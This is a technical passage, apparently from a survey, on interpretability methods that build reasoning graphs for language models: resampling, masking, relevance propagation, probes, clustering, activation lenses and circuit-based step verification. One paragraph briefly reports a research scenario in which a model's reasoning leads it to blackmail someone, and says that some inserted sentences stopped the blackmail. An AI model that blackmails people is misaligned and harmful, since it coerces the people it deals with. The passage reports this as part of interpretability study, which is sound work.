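To compare methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the pieces that each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measured how far the log probability of the later piece fell. AttriCoT caused a larger fall than masking scores in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the test favors AttriCoT over a method based on KL divergence, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to rank pieces. More surprisingly, language models did badly when asked to read a trace and list the steps that mattered. On the grade-school problems, even a model with 120 billion parameters did worse than either method.

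### How far the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared their three measures within each trace, using rank correlations:

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Masking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and masking | 0.19 |

They regard the agreement between masking and resampling as substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. That correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Still, with values this low, graphs built from different measures could have quite different edges. Influence also depends strongly on the distance between steps. Wei and colleagues found that it drops quickly over the first few steps and then levels off, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that masking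 scores predict the logical relations in a text no better than picking the nearest steps.

Both masking and deletion leave a gap in the trace, which the model would not normally encounter. Macar and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, though they tested insertions. In the blackmail scenario, expressions of doubt and similar sentences had little effect when the researchers wrote them or took them from other traces. Such sentences had a much larger effect when the model itself had produced them at that point, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. In maths, by contrast, handwritten sentences failed to affect the next few words in only 9 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the model's own.

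### From token relevance to a graph of text spans

The other construction starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a predicted token's score back to the tokens before it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. These models sometimes hallucinate by adding claims that the documents don't support.

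Hu and colleagues split the documents and the answer into spans, mostly sentences or lines. They use the *AttnLRP* rules to calculate how relevant each earlier token was to each token of the answer. Words such as "the" and "which" depend mainly on nearby grammar, so they keep only content words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations. With C(i) as the content words of the target span i, and r(e, w) as the relevance of an earlier token w to a content word e,

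weight(j → i) = max over w in j of [ average over e in C(i) of r(e, w) ].

Suppose the target has two content words and the source has three tokens, with these invented relevances:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content word 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Content word 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The edge weight is the largest average, 0.4. Averaging over the source tokens as well would give 0.23, and more irrelevant words in the source span would lower this further. But with the maximum, one highly relevant token can create an edge from a span whose meaning is unrelated to the target.

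Hu and colleagues use two rules to choose which edges to keep. The first keeps the k strongest sources of each target span. The second sorts the weights from largest to smallest and keeps those before the largest drop. For the weights 0.50, 0.42, 0.10 and 0.08, the drops are 0.08, 0.32 and 0.02, so the second rule keeps the edges at 0.50 and 0.42. The first rule with k = 3 would also keep the edge at 0.10.

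In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model is asked how to use sesame seeds and suggests grinding them and adding water to make sesame milk. It cites the second passage it was given, but none of the passages describes this. The graph traces the claim to the first and third passages and to the model's own earlier sentences. Hu and colleagues think hallucinated spans typically draw more on what the model has just written and less on the documents.

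### How well the graph detects hallucinations

Hu and colleagues pass each span of an answer, along with the text of its sources, to AlignScore, a small language model pretrained to judge whether one text agrees with another. They train AlignScore further for this task. They classify an answer as hallucinated if the share of bad spans exceeds a chosen threshold.

They tested the system on RAGTruth, which has human labels, and on questions from Dolly-15k, with labels from GPT-4. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question, EigenScore and SEP use the model's activations, and LRP4RAG uses token relevance without grouping it into spans. The table shows the best version of each baseline.

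| Method | RAGTruth, Llama-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-13B | Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 62.2 | 47.6 | 35.0 | 53.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 67.6 | 58.1 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 63.6 | 37.6 | – | – |
| EigenScore | 66.8 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| SEP | 66.3 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LRP4RAG | 73.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 76.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 89.7 |

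The new method comes first in every column, but some of the rows may not be comparable. Hu and colleagues describe their recall as the share of correct answers that pass the detector. The Llama-13B data contains 590 correct and 399 hallucinated answers. SelfCheckGPT's recall of 89.47 percent matches 357 out of 399, and no whole number out of 590 gives that figure. The prompting results fit the same pattern, so recall for these baselines is apparently the share of hallucinated answers caught. A detector that passed every answer would get an F1 score of 75 percent if correct answers were the positive class, but zero if hallucinated answers were.

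Good detection also wouldn't show that the edges are right. AlignScore receives the text of the selected sources but not the edge weights, so the graph may just be a way of finding relevant passages. The results for the two edge rules suggest this, because including weaker edges evidently helped. On Llama-13B, recall rose from 84.8 percent with one source per span to 91.7 percent with 15, while the largest-drop rule, which usually keeps only one or two sources, reached 85.5 percent. Running AlignScore on passages chosen by plain text similarity would show how much the relevance scores add, but none of the baselines does this.

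### Is relevance faithful to the computation?

Hu and colleagues repeatedly describe their graph as faithful to the model's internal reasoning. Part of their argument is that relevance propagation conserves the total score from layer to layer. But many different ways of dividing the score would conserve the total, so conservation alone doesn't show that the graph is faithful. The *AttnLRP* rules also don't conserve relevance strictly.

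They also tested this on 100 RAGTruth samples with Llama-7B, first by adding spans to an empty context from most to least relevant, and separately by removing spans from the full context, starting with the least relevant. The most relevant spans changed the probability of the target text and the model's final vector the most, and removing the least relevant ones had almost no effect.

This is evidence that the ranking carries information about what the model uses. The test is weak, though, because it compares the ranking only with a random order. Ranking spans by closeness to the target, or by the number of words they share with it, might also easily outperform a random order. The experiment also doesn't test whether an edge represents a particular step in the computation, since removing a document span affects everything after it.

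### What each kind of edge includes

In the four-sentence example, if the model had not written the plan in sentence 1, it might not have written "Dallas is in Texas" either, and the answer could have changed. Resampling measures this total effect because it lets the later text change. Masking sentence 1 leaves "Texas" in the text, where the model can still read it when it predicts "Austin".

Bogdan and colleagues describe masking as a measure of direct effects, but it excludes only the indirect effects that pass through changes in the text. Masking sentence 1 also changes the activations at sentence 2, which sentence 3 attends to, so the score for the effect of sentence 1 on sentence 3 includes this indirect route. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher would have to block only sentence 3's attention to sentence 1 and hold the activations at sentence 2 fixed, much as in path patching.

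Relevance scores also don't trace what caused the written tokens, though they include influence that passes through the activations of the sentences in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* follows influence through the written tokens back to the prompt. It reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over methods that link each generated token directly to the prompt.

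These methods require very different amounts of computation. For an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, resampling each of 144 sentences 100 times generates roughly 30 million tokens, because each resample has about 2,100 tokens left to write on average. Masking needs about 145 forward passes, one per sentence plus the normal run. Relevance propagation needs a backward pass for every generated token, which would be about 4,200 for the same trace. Hu and colleagues list this computation as a limitation, and they tested the method on answers to questions about documents, not on long reasoning.

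### When a fact is stated twice

Reasoning models often repeat themselves, which can leave an important step out of the graph. Suppose a trace contains "Dallas is in Texas" twice before the fact is used. If a researcher masks one copy, the model can still use the other, so neither copy gets an edge. Deleting both together would reveal the dependence. The version of AttriCoT that deletes pairs can do this in principle, but for a trace with 100 pieces it tests only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it will usually miss the pair that matters.

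Resampling has the same problem if the other copy comes earlier, because that copy stays in the text that every run starts from. If the other copy comes later, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues designed their stricter measure for this case.

Relevance can give credit to both copies without removing either, but dividing the credit can also remove an edge. Take the earlier weights of 0.50, 0.42, 0.10 and 0.08, and suppose the strongest source now appears twice, with 0.25 for each copy. The sorted weights are now 0.42, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08. The largest drop comes right after the first weight, so the rule keeps only the source at 0.42 and discards both copies of the source that contributed most.

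## Reading dependencies out of hidden states with probes and clustering

Resampling, masking and relevance propagation all build a graph by tracing influence from one step to another. Researchers can instead decode the graph from the model's activations by training a probe to predict, from the vectors for two statements, whether one depends on the other. Probes can also score single steps, for example by importance, but a graph needs predictions about pairs. Once trained, the probe takes little computation to run, and it works even on statements the model has not written. However, it learns from a reference graph, so the graph it returns may describe the structure of the problem rather than how the model solved it.

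### Trees in attention patterns

An early method of this kind, MechanisticProbe, used attention weights. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, measured how much attention each statement in a problem received when the model was about to answer, averaged over the heads of each layer. They passed these numbers to two nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by looking up the most similar labelled cases. One classifier predicted whether a statement was needed for the answer, and the other predicted its height in the reasoning tree. Hou and colleagues chose such simple classifiers so that the probe couldn't learn to solve the problems itself. They also compared each result with the result for a model with random weights:

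score = (F1 − F1 for random weights) / (1 − F1 for random weights).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, then used a probe to identify which numbers the task required and their heights in the reasoning tree. For k from 2 to 8, the probe scored between 77 and 94 percent on identifying the numbers and between 88 and 98 percent on their heights. Before fine-tuning, when GPT-2 couldn't do the task, no score exceeded 26 percent.

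The results were less clear for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in plain English. As the number of statements in a puzzle rose from 4 to 24, the probe's score for identifying the statements needed to solve it fell from 45 to 9 percent. Yet the model answered 86 percent of the longer puzzles correctly. It must have used information that this probe could barely detect, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks the structure being probed for.

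The trees were also very simple. For ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues kept only trees with at most one step of inference, and none of their trees had more than one node at any height above the bottom. The heights therefore determined the whole tree, and the probe never had to identify which of two conclusions a fact supported.

### A transformer that climbs a tree

A probe is more convincing if an intervention tests the same claim. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) combines the two on a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained from scratch to find paths in trees. The input lists the edges of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of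 15,000 unseen trees.

The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of that edge's end. A linear probe at this position barely identified the edge before the first layer (F1 score of 0.11) but identified it perfectly afterwards. Each later layer can find the edge that ends at the current node and copy the node it starts from. If the path is A → B → C → D and the goal is D, layer 2 retrieves C, layer 3 retrieves B and layer 4 retrieves A. The model moves up one level of the tree per layer, for at most five levels.

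To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the head carries only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance. On longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at token positions it no longer needs, and merges them at the end. Swapping the contents of those positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones.

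These experiments go beyond decoding by showing which layer produces each intermediate node and that the output depends on that node. But the model is tiny and has learned only one task, and Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

### Reference graphs from proofs, solutions and programs

Reasoning DAG Probing, the method that Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies probes to the hidden states of ordinary language models. A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows never lead back to a node they have already passed. In such a graph, one fact can support several conclusions and a conclusion can rest on several facts. Zhong and colleagues took their reference graphs from three datasets:

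| Dataset | Problems | Nodes | How they built the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Logic puzzles made of facts and rules | Statements in the proof | From the premises of each rule application to its conclusion, as the dataset's proof gives them |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | Necessary facts and results, as sentences | GPT-5 mini read them off the question and the worked answer |
| TACO | Programming | Statements in a reference program | A converter traced which statements use a variable or sit inside a loop or condition |

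The ProofWriter graphs are the most reliable, since the proofs come with the data. A maths problem often has several solutions, and the GSM8K graph follows the one in the worked answer. The TACO graph describes one program out of many that would work. When the TACO converter finds no specific dependency for a statement, it links the statement to earlier ones, so some of the graph's edges reflect little more than the order of the code.

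### Depth, distance and adjacency

Here is a shortened version of one of the ProofWriter puzzles. Fiona is green. Green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, and smart people are red. Is Fiona red? The proof has four nodes and four edges:

```
green ---> young ---> smart ---> red
  |                     ^
  +---------------------+
```

The final answer, "red", is called the sink. Zhong and colleagues define three properties, all based on the longest path between two nodes:

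depth(v) = (longest path from any node to the sink) − (longest path from v to the sink)

distance(u, v) = longest path from one of the two nodes to the other

adjacency(u, v) = 1 if an edge joins them directly, and 0 otherwise.

The depths are therefore 0 for green, 1 for young, 2 for smart and 3 for red. Green and smart are adjacent, but their distance is 2 because the longest path between them goes through young. With shortest paths, green would be as close to smart as young is, even though young has to come before smart. If no path joins two nodes in either direction, as with two separate premises, their distance is undefined, and Zhong and colleagues leave the pair out when they train the distance probe.

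### The probes

In the main setting, the model's input is the full set of facts and rules followed by the text of a single node, such as "Fiona is smart". Zhong and colleagues average one layer's hidden states over the node's tokens to get a vector z for the node. They repeat this for every node, so the input never contains the steps of the proof in order.

Each of the three probes has a single weight vector w of its own and no constant term. The depth probe computes

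predicted depth(v) = w · z(v).

During training, it sees pairs in which node u is one level deeper than node v, with the loss

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(predicted depth(u) − predicted depth(v)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the prediction for u is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The probe therefore learns to put the nodes in the right order, but its predictions needn't match the true depths.

The other two probes start from the absolute difference between two node vectors, taken entry by entry:

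predicted distance(u, v) = w · |z(u) − z(v)|

predicted adjacency(u, v) = σ(w · |z(u) − z(v)|),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The distance probe minimises the squared error. The adjacency probe minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, with a weighting to correct for the unequal numbers of joined and unjoined pairs. Neither probe can tell which of two nodes comes first, because swapping them leaves the absolute difference unchanged. The direction of each edge has to come from the depth probe.

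### Turning three predictions into a graph

The decoding rule works as follows:

1. Take the node with the highest predicted depth as the sink.
2. Point every possible edge from the node with the lower predicted depth to the node with the higher one. This rules out loops.
3. For every node except the sink, add the outgoing edge with the highest predicted adjacency, using the smaller predicted distance to break ties.
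4. Add every other edge whose predicted distance is at most one threshold and whose predicted adjacency is at least another. Both thresholds come from a separate set of development examples.

Suppose the depth probe gives green 0.2, young 0.9, smart 1.4 and red 2.3, all invented numbers. The order is right, and red is the sink. Suppose also that the thresholds are 2.0 for distance and 0.50 for adjacency, and that the other two probes give these values:

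| Pair | Predicted adjacency | Predicted distance | Result | In the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green → young | 0.80 | 1.1 | Added in step 3 | Yes |
| green → smart | 0.60 | 1.8 | Added in step 4 | Yes |
| green → red | 0.30 | 2.7 | Left out | No |
| young → smart | 0.75 | 1.2 | Added in step 3 | Yes |
| young → red | 0.55 | 1.9 | Added in step 4 | No |
| smart → red | 0.90 | 1.0 | Added in step 3 | Yes |

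The decoded graph has five edges, four of which are correct. Its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/4, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89. Raising the adjacency threshold to 0.58 would remove the false edge. If the depth probe had put "smart" before "young", the edge between them would point the wrong way and count as an error, regardless of the adjacency probe's score.

Step 3 gives every node an outgoing edge, whatever the probes predict. The rule also covers pairs of nodes from separate branches, and the distance probe had no training examples of such pairs.

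### What the probes recover

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three probes improved quickly over the early layers, did best around layer 25 and declined slightly towards the end. In one example with six reference edges, the decoded graph at layer 8 contained up to four of them, along with many wrong edges. At layer 22 it contained five of the six and few wrong edges. By layer 28 it had lost the edge that spanned the most levels. Over the whole test set, recall was higher than precision at every layer, so the decoded graphs tend to have too many edges, as in the worked example.

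Shallow nodes became readable in earlier layers than deep ones, and short edges became readable before long ones. We would expect this order if the model derived the conclusions one after another across its layers. But for the edges, Zhong and colleagues rescaled each group's scores so that its worst layer counts as 0 and its best as 1, so we can see where each kind of edge is easiest to read, but not whether long edges are ever easy to read.

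Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three controls:

- In the first, the model read only the node's own text, without the facts and rules.
- In the second, simple word features replaced the hidden states.
- In the third, they shuffled the correct depths, distances and adjacencies before training.

The probes clearly beat all three controls on ProofWriter. The node's own text carried a weak signal, word features carried less, and shuffling the labels removed nearly all signal. GSM8K showed the same pattern across layers, but the text and word-feature controls did somewhat better there, probably because everyday sentences reveal more about their place in a solution.

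The adjacency results add less than they seem to, because a probe could score well on edges by reading the nodes' levels, without any information about which statement supports which. In the ProofWriter test set, edges join 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of nodes one level apart (90 percent), but only 8 to 11 percent of pairs two to five levels apart. Over these pairs, guessing an edge wherever two nodes are one level apart would give a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 82 percent, for an F1 score of 0.86. A fairer test would score only pairs one level apart, where the probe would have to identify the 10 percent that are not joined, or only pairs further apart, where it would have to identify the few that are.

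### Right and wrong answers during generation

The experiments above probe the model before it has written anything. Zhong and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-14B at various points in its reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens, appended the text of each node and decoded the graph again. At the start, F1 scores were about the same for problems the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. As the model wrote more, the scores rose steadily for the problems it got right and stayed fairly flat for the others.

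For the version of Qwen3-4B that writes long reasoning, the F1 score began to rise before the share of correct answers did. For the base version, which answers early and writes little, the score stayed nearly flat. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored low throughout, while the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models started higher and kept improving. Four models from outside the Qwen3 family also showed better recovery at larger sizes.

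The gap between right and wrong answers could come from the text the model has written, so it doesn't establish that a clearer internal graph leads to a correct answer. A model that is solving the puzzle correctly usually writes down steps of the proof as it goes. Once "Fiona is green and young, so she is smart" is in the text, a model that reads "Fiona is smart" again can find the premises nearby. A trace that goes wrong may never contain that sentence, and a person reading the text might see the same difference. To show that the hidden states add information, one would have to compare the probe's graph with one drawn from the text alone at the same point.

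### The structure of the problem or the route of the model

Because of its inputs and labels, the probe could also succeed without revealing how the model answers questions. In the main setting, the facts and rules determine that proving "Fiona is smart" takes two rule applications. A model that reads this statement after the rules could work out how far it is from the given facts without using that result to answer a question. The hidden states would then encode the structure of the problem, and the probe would find it whether the model answered by following the proof, working backwards or guessing.

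The controls don't address this objection. They show that the signal depends on the facts and rules as well as the node's own words, and that the probe doesn't simply memorise arbitrary labels, but both would also be true if the model represented only the problem. Part of the signal may even have a simpler explanation. The given facts appear word for word in the puzzle and the conclusions don't, so the model could help the probe tell them apart just by registering whether it had seen a sentence before. The first control can't rule this out, because this cue also disappears when the model reads the node alone. A useful addition would be the baseline Hou and colleagues used, a model with random weights, which would show how much a probe can read from an untrained network given the same text.

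The probes on generated mentions come closer to the model's own reasoning, because Zhong and colleagues append nothing and read the hidden states where the model itself states one of the nodes. These scores also rose along with the share of correct answers. However, the procedure looks only for statements in the reference graph, so any other intermediate conclusion the model uses has no node. The labels also still come from the reference proof, so the probe is trained to match that proof even when the model took a different route.

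Only the steering test changes the model's computation. Zhong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of its reasoning and located the mentions of reference nodes. They then added a small vector to the layer 21 hidden states at those mentions, computed with a single gradient step to reduce the combined loss of the three probes. This moved the hidden states towards values from which the probes would decode the reference graph. The model then continued from the edited state. In some runs, they repeated the edit after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

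| | Correct answers out of 363 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 47 |
| Three steering settings | 63, 71 and 73 |

The best setting produced 26 more correct answers, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The smallest gain, 16 answers, could be due to chance, but the larger ones are less likely to be. The directions the probes use therefore appear to have some effect on what the model writes, which decoding alone could not show.

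It's less clear that the effect comes from the graph. The edit is computed from the correct proof, whose deepest node is the final answer. If the model has already mentioned this statement among others, the edit could just mark it as the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues also compared steering only with no steering. An edit of the same size in a random direction, or towards a scrambled graph, might also have corrected some answers by disrupting reasoning that was going to fail. This is a realistic concern because in Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert's opinion, a direction fitted to scrambled labels had well over half the effect of the real one.

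A puzzle with two valid proofs would be a much better test. If the decoded graph matched the proof the model went on to use, and steering towards the other proof made the model use that one instead, this would be strong evidence that the probe decodes more than the problem itself. ProofWriter contains such puzzles, but Hou and colleagues removed them to simplify their analysis.

### Grouping hidden states into nodes

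Clustering builds a reasoning graph without using reference graphs. The researcher cuts a model's written reasoning into segments and averages the hidden states of each segment at one layer. An algorithm such as k-means then sorts the segments, usually from many problems, into k groups with similar averaged vectors. Each group becomes a node. The reasoning on one problem becomes a path through these nodes, with an edge for each move from one segment to the next.

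Three measurements describe the shape of such a graph. A cycle occurs when the walk returns to a node that it has left. The diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes, going by the shortest route (edges can count equally or be weighted by how far apart the groups lie in activation space). The small-world index is high if a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another while any node is still only a few steps from any other:

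small-world index = (C / C for a random graph) / (L / L for a random graph).

C is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are joined to each other, and L is the average shortest path length between nodes. In an invented example, C is 0.3 against 0.1 in a random graph, and L is 2.4 against 2.0, so the index is (0.3 / 0.1) / (2.4 / 2.0) = 3 / 1.2 = 2.5.

In 2025, researchers used these measurements to compare DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the base model it was trained from, on maths problems ranging from grade school to competition level. The reasoning model's graphs had about five cycles per problem, far more than the base model's. They also had larger diameters and a small-world index about six times as high. The differences were greater on harder problems. Among reasoning models of different sizes, cycles were most common at 14 billion parameters, and the diameter was largest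 at 32 billion.

These results fit the way reasoning models write. They go back to check earlier work, which would produce cycles, and they try several approaches, which would increase the diameter. But they also write much longer answers, and length alone creates cycles. Suppose each segment fell into one of 100 groups at random. In an answer of 20 segments, about 2 would fall into a group already visited, compared with about 113 in an answer of 200 segments. Attributing the cycles to the reasoning would require comparing answers of equal length or shuffling the segments and counting again.

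### What the edges of a clustered graph mean

An edge in a clustered graph means that one segment came after another. It doesn't mean that the second used the first. Take this illustrative piece of reasoning:

1. I need the state that Dallas is in, then its capital.
2. Dallas is in Texas.
3. The capital of Texas is Austin.
4. Let me check which state Dallas is in.
5. Yes, Dallas is in Texas.
6. So the capital is Austin.

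The walk has an edge from segment 3 to segment 4, although the check in segment 4 doesn't rely on Austin being the capital. Segment 6 does rely on segment 3, but the two aren't consecutive, so they have no edge unless another part of the walk happens to join their groups. The walk also has cycles, which a dependency graph can't have because nothing can depend on itself. A cycle means only that the model's hidden states became similar to earlier ones, perhaps because the model was repeating a step or using similar words.

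The number of groups, k, also changes the graph. With k = 6, each segment could have its own node, and the graph would be a chain with no cycles and, counting every edge equally, a diameter of 5. With k = 3, the algorithm might group segments 1 and 4 as plans, 2 and 5 as facts about Dallas, and 3 and 6 as facts about the capital. The same text would then form a triangle, which has a cycle and a diameter of 1. This graph could not show that segment 6 depends on segment 3, because both would be the same node.

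Zhong and colleagues could tune their thresholds against known proofs, but there is no correct clustered graph to use for tuning k. A single cycle count or diameter therefore means little. A difference between two models is more credible if it persists over a wide range of k, with the same groups used for both models.

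## Computing node and graph features, and using them to find reasoning errors

Cycle counts and diameters describe the shape of a graph. Researchers can also attach measurements to its nodes and train a classifier on them to distinguish correct reasoning from errors. Machine-learning papers usually call these measurements node features, but they aren't features in the sense of directions in activation space.

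| Measurement | How to compute it | Kind of node |
|---|---|---|
| Activation strength | Read the value of the feature or neuron during the run | Feature |
| Influence on the output | Add up the strengths of all paths from the node to the output | Feature |
| Layer | Record where the node sits, or count active features per layer | Token, feature |
| Pooled hidden state | Average the activations over a step's tokens, at one layer or all layers | Step |
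| Attention received | Average the attention weights from later positions | Token, step |
| Output entropy | Compute −Σ p ln p over the next-token probabilities p | Token, step |
| Estimated importance or confidence | Run a trained probe on the pooled hidden state | Step |
| Decoded description | Translate the activation into words | Token |

Activation strength can mislead for the same reason as an attention weight: it only scales a vector, and that vector may be tiny.

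Entropy is 0.33 if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and 0.69 if it gives them 50 percent each. Entropy rises when the model is uncertain about a result, but also when it could phrase the next sentence in several ways.

A confidence probe estimates whether an answer is right. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) describes one that reads the hidden state of every passage ending in an intermediate answer. The whole trace's confidence comes from the first passage that scores above a threshold, or from the last passage if none does.

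### Reading an activation as words

The simplest way to decode an activation is the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the vector h from an intermediate layer and applies the operations that normally follow the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W(U) · norm(h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W(U) is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The result is the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers leave the vector unchanged. The readouts are often meaningless in early layers, where the model may store information in a different form.

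Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of an output for a small change in each entry of an input. For every layer l, they compute how a change in the vector at position t affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

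J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W(U) · norm(J(l) h)).

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the final layer uses the first for "Dallas" and the second for "Texas". If an intermediate vector is (1, 0), the logit lens returns "Dallas". But if the later layers swap the two dimensions on average, the Jacobian lens maps the vector to (0, 1) and returns "Texas".

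The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and near the end they mostly show the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the most informative range for this model at about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

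The basic lens only has entries for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. The lens may also work less well in small models, since *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to replicate it on GPT-2.

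Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

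‖h − reconstruction‖²,

and the share of variance explained is 1 minus this error divided by the variance of the activations. The share is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king who does not appear in it. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

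Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by intervening on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, adjusted related words, and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

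A description can also do well in training without naming an intermediate result. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text before the activation, and the reconstructor reads the verbaliser's text with the original model's layers, so a good paraphrase of the prompt could produce a similar activation. A description of the Dallas prompt might recover much of the vector at "is" by mentioning Dallas and capitals but not Texas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection in its title, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that such explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate. Like a probe's output, a decoded description is a hypothesis to test with interventions.

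### Measuring the whole graph

The small attribution graph used earlier to explain influence had one token x, two features, two error nodes and one output, joined by seven edges. Its measurements are as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Edges divided by ordered pairs of nodes | 7 / (6 × 5) = 0.23 |
| Average degree | Average number of edges at a node, in either direction | 14 / 6 = 2.33 |
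| Degree centrality of f1 | Its edges divided by the number of other nodes | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Longest path | Edges on the longest route along the arrows | 3 |
| Shortest path from token to output | Edges on the quickest route from x | 2 |
| Share from error nodes | Their part of the total influence on the output | 0.33 |

Betweenness centrality counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. If several shortest paths connect the same two nodes, each counts as an equal fraction. Betweenness is 2.5 for f1 and 0.5 for f2, so f1 is the main hub. A graph without loops has a density of at most 0.5, since each pair of nodes can have an edge in only one direction.

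These values also depend on the transcoders and on pruning, so comparisons between correct and incorrect reasoning must use the same model, transcoders, and pruning settings.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses measurements of this kind to judge single steps of written reasoning. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, most of them at Meta, built it for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

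1. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer on 10 billion tokens of text. Each has 131,072 features and keeps at most 128 active per token.
2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step, with up to 4,096 feature nodes.
3. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that carry about 80 percent of the influence, and compute its measurements.
4. Pass them to a gradient boosting classifier, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

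The measurements fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the top token and the entropy. Node statistics cover influence, activation strength, the number of active features in each layer and the influence of error nodes. Topological statistics include density, edge weights, centrality and path lengths.

The last token's graph shows how the model predicts the token after the step. For "7 * 14 = 98", it doesn't show why the model chose to multiply or how it got 98, although traces of both may still be active at that last token.

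Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, they also asked the model solving the problem to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with the original's. They kept only the steps on which these two checks agreed. In all three kinds of problem, they discarded everything after a solution's first error, because it is unclear whether a later step that calculates correctly from a wrong number counts as correct.

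The main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 50.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
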